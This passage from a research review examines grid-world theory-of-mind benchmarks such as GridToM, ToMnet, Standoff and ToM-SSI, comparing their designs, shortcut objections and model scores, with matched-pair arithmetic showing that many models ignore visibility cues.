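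The third assumption is that agents do not guess about events they have not seen. This is reasonable for a marble, which stays where Sally left it unless someone moves it, but less so for white, which walked into the red room and can walk out again. A person shut in the green room might well say that white is probably still in the red room but could have left. GridToM allows only "red" or "purple", and "red" is the better choice because yellow has no evidence that white is in the purple room. But the answer key records only that yellow believes "red", however long yellow has been behind the door.

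Some grid tests let a model answer that it doesn't know. *HalluWorld* (2026) uses MiniGrid to test whether language models make false statements about a scene. It has 839 questions, some of which allow the answer "can't determine", and a program derives the correct answers from the state of the environment. These questions are about the scene, but a designer could offer the same option in questions about an agent's belief.

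Hu, Li and Xu let agents predict changes they cannot see. Suppose an agent sees that a quantity is 1 at the first time step and 3 at the third, but cannot see it at the second or fourth. Under the ordinary update, the agent would believe it was still 1 at the second step and still 3 at the fourth. With their model, the agent can infer values of 2 and 4 if the quantity changes at a steady rate. This suits a falling ball or a pedestrian walking behind a truck, but the designer has to specify in advance how each quantity changes. White's movements depend on where it wants to go, which yellow has no information about.

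*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities for both beliefs and goals. One set of its grid scenes comes from an earlier psychology experiment, in which a student walks around a campus looking for lunch and cannot always see which food trucks are there. The observer must judge from the student's route which truck the student wants and where the student thinks it is. An agent's beliefs must agree with what it has observed but can be uncertain about everything else. A written description of the situation helps determine which objects the agent can observe, so the observation rule can differ between scenes.

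This method is closer to how people reason about one another, but it has no fixed answer key. Ying and colleagues accept that such questions have no single correct answer, and they score a system by how closely its ratings correlate with those of human participants. Testers have to recruit people for each new set of scenes, and a high score means that the system agrees with those people, who may be wrong about the agent.

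## Observer networks and agents trained inside grids

In GridToM, the tested system answers questions about what an agent believes. An older group of tests uses no questions. In some, a neural network watches an agent and predicts its next move. In others, the network controls an agent in the grid, and its reward depends on what another agent has seen. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used small networks trained from scratch on one task, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. But they started a debate about shortcuts that also applies to newer grid tests.

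### How ToMnet predicts an agent's moves

Rabinowitz and colleagues designed ToMnet to predict the behaviour of agents it had never encountered. Nobody tells it how far an agent can see. It receives recordings of the agent in four earlier mazes, the agent's moves so far in the current maze, and the present state of the whole board. Three connected networks process this material:

- The character network turns each earlier recording into eight numbers and adds the results together. The total can capture lasting traits, such as which object the agent prefers.
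- The mental-state network processes the current maze up to the present moment and produces 32 numbers for each cell of the board.
- The prediction network combines both summaries with the present board. It gives a probability for each possible next action, for each object the agent might end up taking, and for where the agent will spend its time.

Training adjusts all three networks together. For next-action predictions, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that ToMnet gave to the action the agent took. In an experiment with three kinds of agent, the average penalty on new agents was 1.12 with neither the character network nor the mental-state network, 0.86 with only the character network, 0.98 with only the mental-state network and 0.73 with both. The drop from 1.12 to 0.73 means that the probability ToMnet gave to a typical action rose from about 33% to 48%.

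The mazes are 11-by-11 grids with up to six walls, four coloured objects and a star. An agent earns one reward for reaching the star and another for then taking its preferred object. Taking any other coloured object ends the episode. In the main false-belief experiment, each agent had a memory and saw only the 5-by-5 block of cells around it. The agents learned by trial and error, so unlike the scripted triangles in GridToM, they acted on the information they had gathered.

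### Swapping objects behind an agent's back

When an agent steps on the star, the four coloured objects instantly change places with probability 0.1. The agent sees the change only if it happens within two cells. Otherwise, its input stays the same, and it heads for the place where it last saw its preferred object. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 such agents and tested it on 40 others.

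They also built a version of the Sally-Anne task. The agent sees its preferred blue object, then has to walk to the star before it can return. Lengthening the walk puts the object out of sight at the moment of the swap. The measure is how much the swap reduces the agent's probability of turning back:

(*p*(back, no swap) − *p*(back, swap)) / *p*(back, no swap)

A value of 1 means the swap stops the agent from turning back, and 0 means it has no effect. The agents became much less likely to turn back after a swap they could see, but a swap out of view did not change their behavior. ToMnet predicted the same pattern, even though its input included every swap.

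In randomly generated mazes, ToMnet's predictions matched the agents' behaviour less closely. The agents' next moves often changed when a swap was in view and never when it was out of view, but ToMnet predicted a weaker but nonzero effect for distant swaps. It had learned a gradual visibility boundary instead of the exact one. The exact boundary was hard to learn because ToMnet had to infer it from behaviour, and agents with slightly different fields of view often behave alike. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on a mixed population, its character network easily separated agents with a 3-by-3 view from the others but hardly distinguished 7-by-7 from 9-by-9.

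The researchers were most surprised that ToMnet made qualitatively the same predictions about swaps when it was trained on the same agents in mazes where swaps never happened. This is probably because ordinary mazes already contain the relevant evidence. An agent that has not yet seen its preferred object doesn't head straight for it, and an agent that saw it earlier goes back to it. A network can learn from this that agents act on what they have seen rather than on what is actually in the maze.

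Another version of ToMnet predicted beliefs directly. The agents had learned to report, for each object, a probability for each of the 121 cells and for the object being absent. ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour, and its predictions again showed a soft boundary. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this training needs access to other agents' beliefs, which an observer in the real world would rarely have.

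Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, obtained similar results without a neural network. Their observer model stores each step it observes as a memory of a position, an action and an outcome, and gives more weight to recent and frequent memories. Nguyen and Gonzalez compared the model with 198 people who watched agents in 11-by-11 grids and then predicted where the agents would go in new ones. The model and the people did about equally well, though neither did very well. The model correctly predicted the agent's final object 60% of the time in easy grids and 35% in hard ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

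The human participants did not take the grid version of the Sally-Anne task, so comparing them with the model does not show that it handles false beliefs as people do. The model did predict that agents would return to the old location after an unseen swap. However, Nguyen and Gonzalez had given it the distance of each swap, and it learned how often agents turned back at each distance. When it observed agents that moved at random, it treated their failure to turn back as a sign that they had seen the swap.

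More recent observer networks mostly predict goals and intentions. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet to teams of agents. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar network in the cooking game Overcooked to predict, for example, whether a partner intends to pick up an onion. *MindZero* (2026) uses a flat grid, where a model must infer which two coloured blocks a person wants to bring together.

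### Agents that compete for food

ToMnet only observes other agents, but in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) had the tested network act inside the grid. They adapted an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other with food between them. A dominant chimpanzee usually takes any food that both can reach, but the subordinate got more of the food when a piece was hidden from the dominant animal.

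In the grid version, the network controls the subordinate and the dominant agent does not learn. The subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant cannot see, loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see, and loses 0.1 for each time step. Each agent sees everything in the half of the board in front of it. After 20 million steps of training, the best agent took the food in 93.38% of the scenes where it should have and left it alone in 99.3% of the others. The second figure is not enough on its own, because an agent that never approached the food would score 100% on it.

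Which view worked better depended on whether the agent had to move. In a separate test without movement, a network only had to judge whether the dominant could see the food. With a fixed, map-like view, it exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the training data. With a view centred on the subordinate, it reached only about 83% after twenty. When the agent had to walk, only agents with a view centred on themselves and actions relative to the direction they faced ("forward" instead of "north") learned the task well. Steering is therefore an auxiliary demand of this task, which a test with questions avoids.

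Labash and colleagues proposed calling their agents' ability "level 0" perspective-taking because the agents had practised the same task for thousands of episodes, whereas chimpanzees and children solve level-1 tasks without training on them.

### Standoff

Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2007 that the feeding experiments could not show that chimpanzees reason about what others know, because a chimpanzee might have learned to avoid food that a dominant animal's eyes had pointed towards. *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) describes the remedy Penn and Povinelli proposed. The animal first learns to find food alone, then learns to give way to a fully informed competitor. It then faces at least eight new situations in which the competitor has missed some events or has a false belief.

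Standoff is a grid version of this design, built on MiniGrid. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, in *Standoff* (2024), place a player and an opponent on opposite sides of five boxes. Someone hides a large treat and a small treat in the boxes and may then move them, while a wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent goes for the best treat it knows about, and it wins if both choose the same box. The player's best choice therefore depends on the opponent's belief:

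| What the opponent has seen | Where it goes | Player's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | The large treat | Small treat |
| Only the small treat, which has not moved | The small treat | Large treat |
| The large treat, but not its later move to an empty box | The box the large treat has left | Large treat |
| Only the small treat, which then swapped places with the large one out of its view | The small treat's old box, which now holds the large treat | Small treat |

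In the last row, the opponent doesn't know that the large treat exists but will get it by accident. A player that reasons "it never saw the large treat, so I can take it" chooses wrongly.

The events can occur in 296 orders, and varying their timing and location brings the total to 47,040 trials. The researchers sorted these by whether an opponent was present and by whether it had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which makes nine combinations of beliefs. A small network with a memory received five frames and picked one of the five boxes, without having to move. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

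The network got at least 97% right when it was trained on every combination. When it was trained on fewer, it still did well on those but often failed on the rest. In the version closest to Penn and Povinelli's design, it trained on all the trials without an opponent and on those with a fully informed one. It then did poorly whenever an opponent had missed something. In general, it transferred well to new combinations when the same size of treat was usually the right choice, and badly otherwise. Michelson and colleagues concluded that it tended to learn "shallow mechanical patterns".

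Part of this failure came from the training. If every opponent in training is fully informed, "take the small treat when someone is there" is always right, so nothing in the data favours a rule about belief over this one. A chimpanzee would come to the task with years of experience of other chimpanzees. The test is fairer when the training set includes opponents who knew about both treats, were wrong about both, or had seen neither, because the network has then met all three states of belief. The network trained on that set still showed the same uneven transfer when, for example, an opponent was right about one treat and wrong about the other.

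In a follow-up, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda looked for the part that fails to transfer. They wrote a program that solves every trial by working out what each player sees, believes and decides in separate steps, then replaced some of the steps with small networks. Judging when the opponent's view was blocked transferred worst. When a network trained on simpler trials handled that step, the system got only 40% to 52% of the hardest trials right. Making the network use the same machinery for itself and its opponent did not reliably help. The weak point was thus perspective-taking, which has to come before any reasoning about belief.

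### SymmToM

In Standoff, only one player has to think about the other. In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Melanie Sclar, Graham Neubig and Yonatan Bisk introduced SymmToM, in which every agent has the same abilities and faces the same problem. Three or four agents share a board of 6 by 6 or 12 by 12 cells. Each starts with some pieces of information, and on every turn it can move one cell and say one piece aloud, which only its neighbours can hear. It earns rewards for learning new pieces and for telling others something they don't know. An agent that has collected every piece can visit its own base for a further reward, after which it forgets what the others told it.

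The researchers trained several kinds of network for 60,000 episodes. The simplest had no memory. Others kept a running table of which agent knew which piece, and an "oracle" received the correct table at every turn. For comparison, a hand-written script sent all the agents to the centre, where they recited everything they knew in turn until they had all the pieces. The average rewards per agent in three of the twelve settings were:

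| Setting | No memory | Best network with its own table | Oracle | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, 6 × 6 board, 4 pieces | 34 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 agents, 12 × 12 board, 6 pieces | 33 | 61 | 40 | 58 |
| 4 agents, 12 × 12 board, 12 pieces | 14 | 16 | 33 | 99 |

Sclar and colleagues regard the gap between the oracle and the other networks as evidence that modelling other agents' knowledge remained an open problem. The first row fits this reading. In the last row, though, the oracle had perfect information about what everyone knew and still earned a third of what the script did, so its main difficulty was deciding where to go and what to say. The script also poses a problem for the claim that the game requires theory of mind, because it keeps no record of what anyone else knows.

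The researchers also staged small scenes to test particular abilities. Most networks, as well as the oracle, failed the tests of simple memory and of working out what others had said out of earshot. On a test of second-order reasoning, the oracle succeeded 76% of the time and the network with no memory 74%. Because these scores are almost the same, the test cannot be measuring how well a network keeps track of others' knowledge.

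### The shortcut objection

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that results like these have a general weakness. Training rewards a network for its score and for nothing else. If a simple rule earns the same score as theory of mind, the network has no reason to learn anything more. Three of the four authors had worked on the food-competition agents, which are their main example. They suggest these shortcuts:

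- In the food task, the subordinate may combine the dominant's position and orientation with the position of the food, without representing what the dominant sees.
- In the false-belief tests of ToMnet and of Nguyen and Gonzalez's model, the observer may use positions and distances between elements.
- In games where two players repeatedly cooperate or defect, copying the other player's last move can earn a good score without predicting what that player will do.
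- When three agents have to cover three landmarks, the starting layout may be enough to settle who goes where.
- In the card game Hanabi, where players give one another hints, a network can exploit statistical regularities in play.

They present these shortcuts as possibilities and do not claim that the networks used them. They also point out that researchers have the same dispute about chimpanzees and infants, and that adults use shortcuts too when they are busy with something else. A shortcut may therefore resemble what people do, but it is likely to fail when the situation changes.

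The food example cannot show whether an agent uses level-1 perspective-taking or the proposed shortcut. The board had no obstacles, so whether the dominant could see the food depended only on the dominant's position and orientation and the food's position. Both methods combine these three facts, so they give the same answer in every scene the task can produce. A wall between the dominant and the food would separate them, because a rule based only on position and orientation would still treat the food as visible.

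ToMnet has the same problem. Its agents see a square block of cells, so "within two cells" and "visible" mean the same thing for an agent with a 5-by-5 view. But distance alone isn't enough to predict that an agent will return to the old location. ToMnet also has to use the object's position before the swap. A rule that combines distance with the object's last visible position is close to the belief update behind GridToM's answer key. It is doubtful whether ToMnet would still predict correctly if something other than distance, such as a closed door, limited the agent's view.

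### Testing on new agents and new situations

One reply to the objection is that ToMnet was tested on agents it had never observed. This rules out memorising individual agents, and in the experiment with three kinds of agent, the penalty was almost the same for new agents (0.73) as for familiar ones (0.72). But the 40 test agents came from only ten trained networks, each used in four versions that differed only in which colour the agent preferred. The 40 training agents came from ten other networks made in the same way. All of the agents had learned the same task with the same field of view, so a shortcut that worked on the training agents would probably also work on the test agents.

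The training without swaps is a better reply, because ToMnet could not have learned a special rule for a kind of event it had never seen. It could still have learned from ordinary mazes that distant objects don't affect an agent's next move. The mixed population counts against the simplest version of that explanation, since no single fixed distance would suit agents with different fields of view. Together, these results suggest that ToMnet had learned something general about how its agents used what they had seen, but only in mazes where distance determined what they had seen.

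Standoff holds out whole combinations of beliefs from training, which is closer to what the objection calls for, and its results mostly support Aru and colleagues. A network with at least 97% accuracy on familiar combinations often failed on new ones made from the same boxes, treats and walls. This shows that a high score on scenes like those in training is weak evidence of theory of mind, even when the test is carefully designed and has tens of thousands of trials. It does not prove that ToMnet relied on shortcuts, since the networks and tasks were different.

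Aru and colleagues propose letting agents learn in open-ended environments such as XLand, where they face a wide range of cooperative and competitive games, and testing them afterwards, instead of training networks on a single task. They reason that children develop theory of mind without practising the Sally-Anne task, which only measures the ability. *BeliefNest* (2025) is a step towards richer settings of this kind. It runs false-belief tasks in the video game Minecraft and explicitly records what each agent believes, including its beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

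A varied environment makes any one shortcut less useful, but it does not guarantee that a network will learn to reason about beliefs. Aru and colleagues say that more complex tasks are not enough, and that nobody knew whether agents trained in XLand used theory of mind. They therefore also recommend looking inside the network for a representation of what another agent sees or believes, then removing it to see whether performance suffers. If it doesn't, the network was probably using a shortcut or did not need that representation for the task.

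## Question tests for language and vision-language models, and their scores

The networks in ToMnet and Standoff were trained on grid scenes before testing. Language models, and vision-language models that also take in pictures or video, usually take grid tests without such training. The tester describes the scene in a prompt, explains the rules and asks a multiple-choice question. Since the test has no training scenes, the model cannot have learned a shortcut from them. But it faces more auxiliary demands, because it has to read an unfamiliar board, follow new rules and answer in the required format.

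### 2D-ATOMS and the board as text

*Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* included a pilot test, 2D-ATOMS, with ten tasks of 100 questions each. Nine of the tasks cover seven kinds of mental state that psychologists identified in a review of studies of young children: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts and non-literal communication. The tenth is a reality check, in which the model only has to identify which of two objects an agent is closer to after a series of moves.

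The prompt is text only. It gives the size of the board, the position and colour of each object, and the actions an agent can take. It then shows the board as rows of letters, with W for a wall and an arrowhead for the agent, and lists every action with the agent's new position.

In one example, an agent is heading for one of two objects, and the prompt does not say which. A grey key lies directly below the agent, and a red box lies two columns to the right and two rows down. The agent turns to face the key, keeps turning, walks two cells to the right and faces down. The model must predict whether the agent's next action will be left, right or forward. The answer is "forward", because the agent is now in the same column as the box and facing it. The model has to work this out from coordinates and turns, whereas a person could see it at a glance in a drawing.

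In the belief tasks, the model chooses between two whole boards. While Red is shut in Room 1, Green moves a ball from Room 2, where Red last saw it, to Room 3. One board shows the ball in Room 2 and the other shows it in Room 3, and the model picks the one Red is more likely to believe. In the second-order version, Green then shuts itself in Room 2, and Red goes to Room 3 and finds the ball. Green has not seen this, so Green should still think Red believes the ball is in Room 2.

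The second-order scene is well designed in that a model that works out only what Red believes will get it wrong, because Red's actual belief (Room 3) differs from the belief Green attributes to Red (Room 2). But a model that always chose the board with the ball in its old room would get both scenes right. Ma and colleagues mention that they can vary what each agent sees, but they report one accuracy figure per task, without separating true beliefs from false ones.

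GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were tested in 2023, so the results are dated. GPT-4 did best at recognising which stage of a three-step plan an agent had reached, scoring 91% without a worked example and 96% with one, compared with 33% for guessing. Both models had more trouble with agents' preferences, perceptual limits, knowledge gaps and second-order beliefs. Neither a worked example nor an instruction to reason step by step helped consistently.

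On the reality check, GPT-4 scored 83% without an example and 95% with one. These questions involve no mental states, so some of its mistakes on the other tasks were probably also mistakes in reading the board. In the task on non-literal communication, an agent claims to have visited an object, and the model has to judge whether this is true. The model can answer from the list of moves alone, without considering what the agent believes or whether it means to deceive.

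### ToM-SSI and groups of agents

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling (2025), in *ToM-SSI*, object that most tests are variations on the Sally-Anne task and involve at most two agents. Their test has 6,000 questions about groups of three or four. As in SymmToM, each agent starts with some pieces of information and hears only what its neighbours say. A program places each scene in one of 121 everyday settings, such as a kitchen where the pieces of information are ingredients for a dish. The model receives the grid as either a still picture or text characters.

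Each agent knows where the others start, how they move and what they know at first, but has to infer what they learn later. Each scene comes with a question about perception, one about belief and one about intention.

Suppose a cook, A0, knows two of four ingredients, and her neighbour A1 names a third. The perception question is whether A0 learns it, and the belief question is which ingredient she thinks she still lacks. The intention question is whom she will approach next. Bortoletto and colleagues calculate the answer by adding up what A0 could learn from each cook and what she could share:

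*U*(*k*) = number of pieces A0 can learn from *k* + number of pieces A0 can share with *k*

A3 knows the ingredient A0 is missing and lacks two that A0 knows, so *U*(A3) = 1 + 2 = 3. A2 also knows the missing ingredient but lacks only one that A0 knows, so *U*(A2) = 1 + 1 = 2. A0 should therefore go to A3. A model that wrongly infers that A0 did not hear A1 would count two missing ingredients instead of one. Since A2 knows both, the model would probably send A0 to A2.

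The other tasks vary what A0 can hear and what she wants. In some, she wants to keep the others ignorant, so she should repeat something they all know. In the last, she wants to help one agent and obstruct another, so she must avoid telling the ally anything it could usefully pass on.

Twenty people answered 45 questions each, using the pictures. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which people and two models from 2024 got all three questions right.

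| Task | People, picture | GPT-4o, picture | GPT-4o, text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picture | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 hears a neighbour speak | 85.0 | 9.5 | 39.8 | 6.2 | 42.5 |
| A0 sees two agents talk but cannot hear them | 78.3 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 |
| A0 wants to help an agent but is unsure what it has just learned | 83.3 | 25.8 | 58.5 | 18.2 | 61.8 |
| The same scene, but A0 wants to obstruct | 81.7 | 22.2 | 45.8 | 18.8 | 61.3 |
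| A0 wants to help one agent and obstruct another | 73.3 | 0.0 | 51.7 | 11.8 | 71.8 |

The best model on the picture version, o4-mini, averaged about 19% over the five tasks. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the models' theory of mind is "severely limited", but much of the difficulty lies in reading the picture. On the perception question in the first task, GPT-4o got 98.0% right from text and 14.2% from the picture. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would give 50%, so the model was apparently misreading the pictures consistently. The researchers examined its answers and found that it often invented a coordinate system, changed it from one scene to the next and put agents in the wrong cells. It did better when it described positions relative to one another, such as one agent being to the right of another.

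With text, Claude scored 71.8% on the last task, close to the human score of 73.3%, although the people saw pictures, which made their task somewhat different. The scene with the inaudible conversation is better evidence of a problem with belief, because it was hard in both formats. Each of the two talking agents starts with the piece the other lacks, and both want to share. A0 should conclude that both now know everything, even though she heard nothing. From text, Claude answered only 21.2% of these belief questions correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, another model from 2024, answered 75.8% correctly. The researchers also read the answers of a smaller model, Llama 3.2 11B, and found that most of its errors came from ignoring the prompt's statement that agents know what the others start with.

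Other scores are hard to read as measures of theory of mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 8.2% on the perception question in the first task when given text, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash got 45.0%. The gap seems more likely to come from a problem with the form of the newer model's answers than from such a large loss of ability.

High scores on belief questions also may not show that a model tracks what agents believe. In the last task, GPT-4o, working from the picture, got 0% of the perception questions and 100% of the belief questions right. It could do this because the belief question asks which piece of information an agent lacks, and the prompt lists what every agent knows at the start. In the third and fourth tasks, A0 does not hear which of two missing pieces one agent tells another, so either piece counts as correct for A0's guess. A model that wrongly assumes A0 heard everything would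 name the piece the agent actually mentioned and still be marked correct.

ToM-SSI has no matched pairs that would expose this assumption. As Bortoletto and colleagues describe the tasks, the agents in the perception question are always close enough to communicate by the time it matters, so whether the right answer is "yes" or "no" depends only on the question's wording. Requiring three correct answers makes a lucky guess less likely, but it does not show whether a model would answer differently if the listener stood too far away.

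### How Li and colleagues ran GridToM

In GridToM, models answer the same belief questions with video and text, with video only and with text only. Li and colleagues used 500 of its 648 matched pairs for these tests and kept the remaining 148 for experiments on the models' internal activity.

The models received only seven frames of each video: four key frames and three from the intervals between them. The researchers chose this number so that every model could process the input without errors. They did not train the models on the task, and they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero.

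The text describes what the yellow agent can see as well as how the agents move. In the closed-door version, yellow "cannot see anything happening outside the green room". In the open-door version, yellow can see everything outside the room. A model given the text therefore only has to work out what yellow believes as a result, while a model given only the video must also work out what yellow can see.

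Twelve people aged 23 to 32 provided the human baseline. Each answered questions about 100 randomly chosen scenes from the test set. The group is small, but large enough to check whether people can understand the scenes and agree with the answer key.

### First-order scores

The first-order question is which room yellow believes white is in at the end. Each cell in the table gives the percentage correct on true-belief scenes, the percentage correct on false-belief scenes and the pair score, in that order. Doubao is a family of models from the Chinese company ByteDance. Li and colleagues used one Doubao model in the two video conditions and a different one for text only, and did the same with DeepSeek.

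| | Video and text | Video only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 / 99.9 / 99.8 | 84.6 / 99.8 / 84.6 | 98.0 / 98.1 / 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 / 100 / 6.2 | 69.6 / 30.4 / 5.6 | 14.2 / 100 / 14.2 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 16.8 / 100 / 16.8 | 46.6 / 55.8 / 7.2 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| DeepSeek (VL2-small; V3 for text) | 68.4 / 43.8 / 13.4 | 55.6 / 44.0 / 2.8 | 84.4 / 100 / 84.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6 / 97.0 / 23.6 | 52.2 / 48.6 / 5.2 | 48.6 / 66.2 / 14.8 |
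| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | 53.2 / 42.8 / 0.8 | 50.8 / 48.2 / 0.4 | 40.8 / 56.4 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 0.0 / 100 / 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | 77.8 / 47.6 / 25.4 |

Given video and text, GPT-4o answered every false-belief question correctly, marginally better than people did. On the true-belief versions of the same scenes, it was right only 31 times out of 500. It nearly always named the room white had left, even though, according to the text, yellow could see out. If the test had included only false-belief scenes, GPT-4o would have appeared level with people. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to patterns that models have learned from false-belief stories.

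Some models behaved differently. Doubao's text model answered all 1,000 questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3 got 84.4% of the pairs right. Llama 3.3 named the old room every time. So at least one model available in early 2025 could adjust its answer to what yellow saw, provided the text stated what yellow could see. The results don't show whether it could have worked this out from the video, because the researchers used a different Doubao model there.

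When people saw only the video, their score on true-belief scenes fell from 99.9% to 84.6%, while their score on false-belief scenes hardly changed. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the rule about open doors, which conflicts with physical intuition, and to the lack of text to remind people of it, so difficulty with beliefs is an unlikely cause.

In the text-only condition, people made a few errors of both kinds. Li and colleagues think this was because the amount of text confused some participants.

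The researchers also asked the three simpler questions about each scene, which covered the agents' colours and the rooms they entered. With video and text, people got 99.9% of these right, Doubao 76.0%, GPT-4o 75.9%, Qwen2-VL 69.4% and LLaVA 37.4%. GPT-4o missed about a quarter of these questions but none of the false-belief ones, so it is doubtful that its perfect false-belief score came from following each scene closely. DeepSeek's vision model scored only 5.9%, mainly because 89.9% of its responses were invalid, so this score is weak evidence about how well it understood the scenes.

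### Why the pair score matters

Both versions of a GridToM scene offer the same two rooms as answers. The new room is right if the door is open, and the old room if it is closed. There are four possible combinations of answers to a pair, and the published scores are enough to work out how often each occurred. For GPT-4o with video only, they are:

| Answer when the door is open | Answer when the door is closed | Result | Share of pairs |
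|---|---|---|---|
| New room | Old room | Both right | 5.6% |
| New room | New room | Only true belief right | 64.0% |
| Old room | Old room | Only false belief right | 24.8% |
| Old room | New room | Both wrong | 5.6% |

The true-belief score (TB) is the sum of the first two rows, and the false-belief score (FB) is the sum of the first and third. Adding TB and FB therefore counts the first row twice. Subtracting it twice leaves the pairs for which the model gave the same answer both times:

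Share with an unchanged answer = TB + FB − 2 × pair score

Opening or closing the door made no difference to GPT-4o's answer in 88.8% of pairs (69.6 + 30.4 − 11.2).

Someone who tossed a coin for each scene would get both answers right in 25% of pairs, give the same answer twice in 50%, and get both wrong in 25%. GPT-4o has the same average accuracy as the coin, 50%, but its pair score is only 5.6% because it usually gave the same answer to both scenes, which always makes one answer wrong. When its answer did change, it got both scenes right exactly as often as it got both wrong. Overall, GPT-4o therefore got no useful information from the door.

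Most of the other models also repeated their answers when they had only the video. The share of unchanged answers was 88.0% for Doubao, 90.4% for Qwen2-VL and 98.2% for LLaVA. For people it was 15.2%, and nearly all of those answers came from pairs in which they treated yellow as unable to see through the open door.

The pair scores for GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL cast doubt on a conclusion by Li and colleagues, who write that GPT-4o, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL did better with video alone and take this as a sign that text had been misleading the models. When they removed the text, GPT-4o's true-belief score rose from 6.2% to 69.6%, but its false-belief score fell from 100% to 30.4% and its pair score slipped from 6.2% to 5.6%. The model had mostly switched from naming the old room to naming the new one. Qwen2-VL's pair score dropped from 23.6% to 5.2%.

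Comparing a pair score with the 25% expected from random guessing can also make a model look worse than it is. Mistral's pair score from text was 25.4%, but it never got both answers in a pair wrong (100 − 77.8 − 47.6 + 25.4 = 0). Its answer changed in about a quarter of the pairs, always in the right direction. With random guessing, the answer changes in half of the pairs, and half of those changes are wrong. The difference between right and wrong changes equals TB + FB − 100, which is 25.4 points for Mistral and zero for GPT-4o with video only. Mistral was therefore responding to the information about the door, though not often enough to do well.

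This arithmetic assumes that each answer names one of the two rooms. That assumption is unreliable for DeepSeek's vision model, which gave many invalid responses to the basic questions. The arithmetic also does not explain why an answer stayed the same. A model may favour one room, one colour or the first option in the list, or it may miss the door in the seven frames it receives.

### Second-order scores

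In the second-order questions, "true belief" means that white is right about what yellow believes, and "false belief" means that white is mistaken. White can be right about a yellow agent that saw the move and also about one that missed it, so the true-belief set contains scenes with the new room as the answer and scenes with the old room. A model that always named the old room would get half of an evenly divided set right. GPT-4o and Doubao both scored exactly 50.0% on it with video and text, which is what such a habit would produce. (The paper's prose gives Doubao 0% on second-order questions, but its table gives 50.0%.)

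The pair scores are again more informative:

| | Video and text | Video only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.8 | 81.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 3.4 | 39.9 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 17.1 | 1.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek (VL2-small; V3 for text) | 7.0 | 3.7 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.4 | 2.1 | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 23.7 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | 14.5 |

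Language models given the text-only version do much better than the models given video, but their best score is 50.9%, while people get 96.3%. Li and colleagues write that the language models "excel", which is too strong. Doubao's text model had answered every first-order question correctly, so the extra step of reasoning about what white knew evidently caused it trouble.

GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern. From text, it got 14.2% of first-order pairs right and 39.9% of second-order pairs. Llama's score also rose, from 0% to 23.7%. The scores should have fallen if the second-order questions were just harder versions of the first-order ones. They probably rose because the two sets pair different scenes. In some second-order scenes, yellow opens or closes its door just as white looks at it, and the text describes this explicitly. A higher second-order score is therefore not evidence that a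 model handles beliefs about beliefs better than beliefs about the world.

### Newer models

The models in the GridToM comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. More recent grid results come from *MindZero*, which tested models from late 2025 on 300 two-choice questions. The board is a ten-by-ten grid with eight objects and up to 20 obstacles, and a picture shows the path a person has taken so far. In one example, the model is told that the person wants to put something next to the yellow square, and must say whether the person is more likely to pick up the orange square or the green one.

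GPT-5.2 got 50.7% right, about the same as guessing, and allowing it to reason before answering made no difference. Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.7%. The large open model Qwen3-VL-235B scored 39.3%. Two much smaller Qwen models scored 37.7% and 43.3% before training on this kind of scene, and above 90% after. Even small models can therefore learn the task, and the large models' low scores may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the format.

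Difficulty reading pictures does not seem to fully explain the low scores. *MindZero* also tried two methods that guide a model through possible goals, and gave them the coordinates and the person's moves as text. GPT-5.2 reached only 57.3% with either method.

These questions are about goals, and both the person and the model can see the whole board, so the questions do not test false belief. The results do show that some fairly recent models still had trouble interpreting movement on a grid. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), the group behind GridToM, tested Gemini 3 Flash on *EgoToM*, which uses footage from cameras that people wore. The model answered 51.3% of the belief questions correctly, compared with about 72% for people. That score and the *MindZero* scores are overall accuracy figures, without matched true-belief and false-belief versions of each scene. They do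 not show whether newer models would still give the same answer when the door was open as when it was closed.

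## Using matched pairs to examine a model's internal activity

A model that answers a GridToM question wrongly may have misread the scene, failed to work out what yellow saw, or worked it out and still given its usual answer. Because the answer alone does not show which of these happened, Li and colleagues also examined the numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer. They wanted to know whether what yellow believes can be told apart from what is true in this internal activity, even when the answer is wrong.

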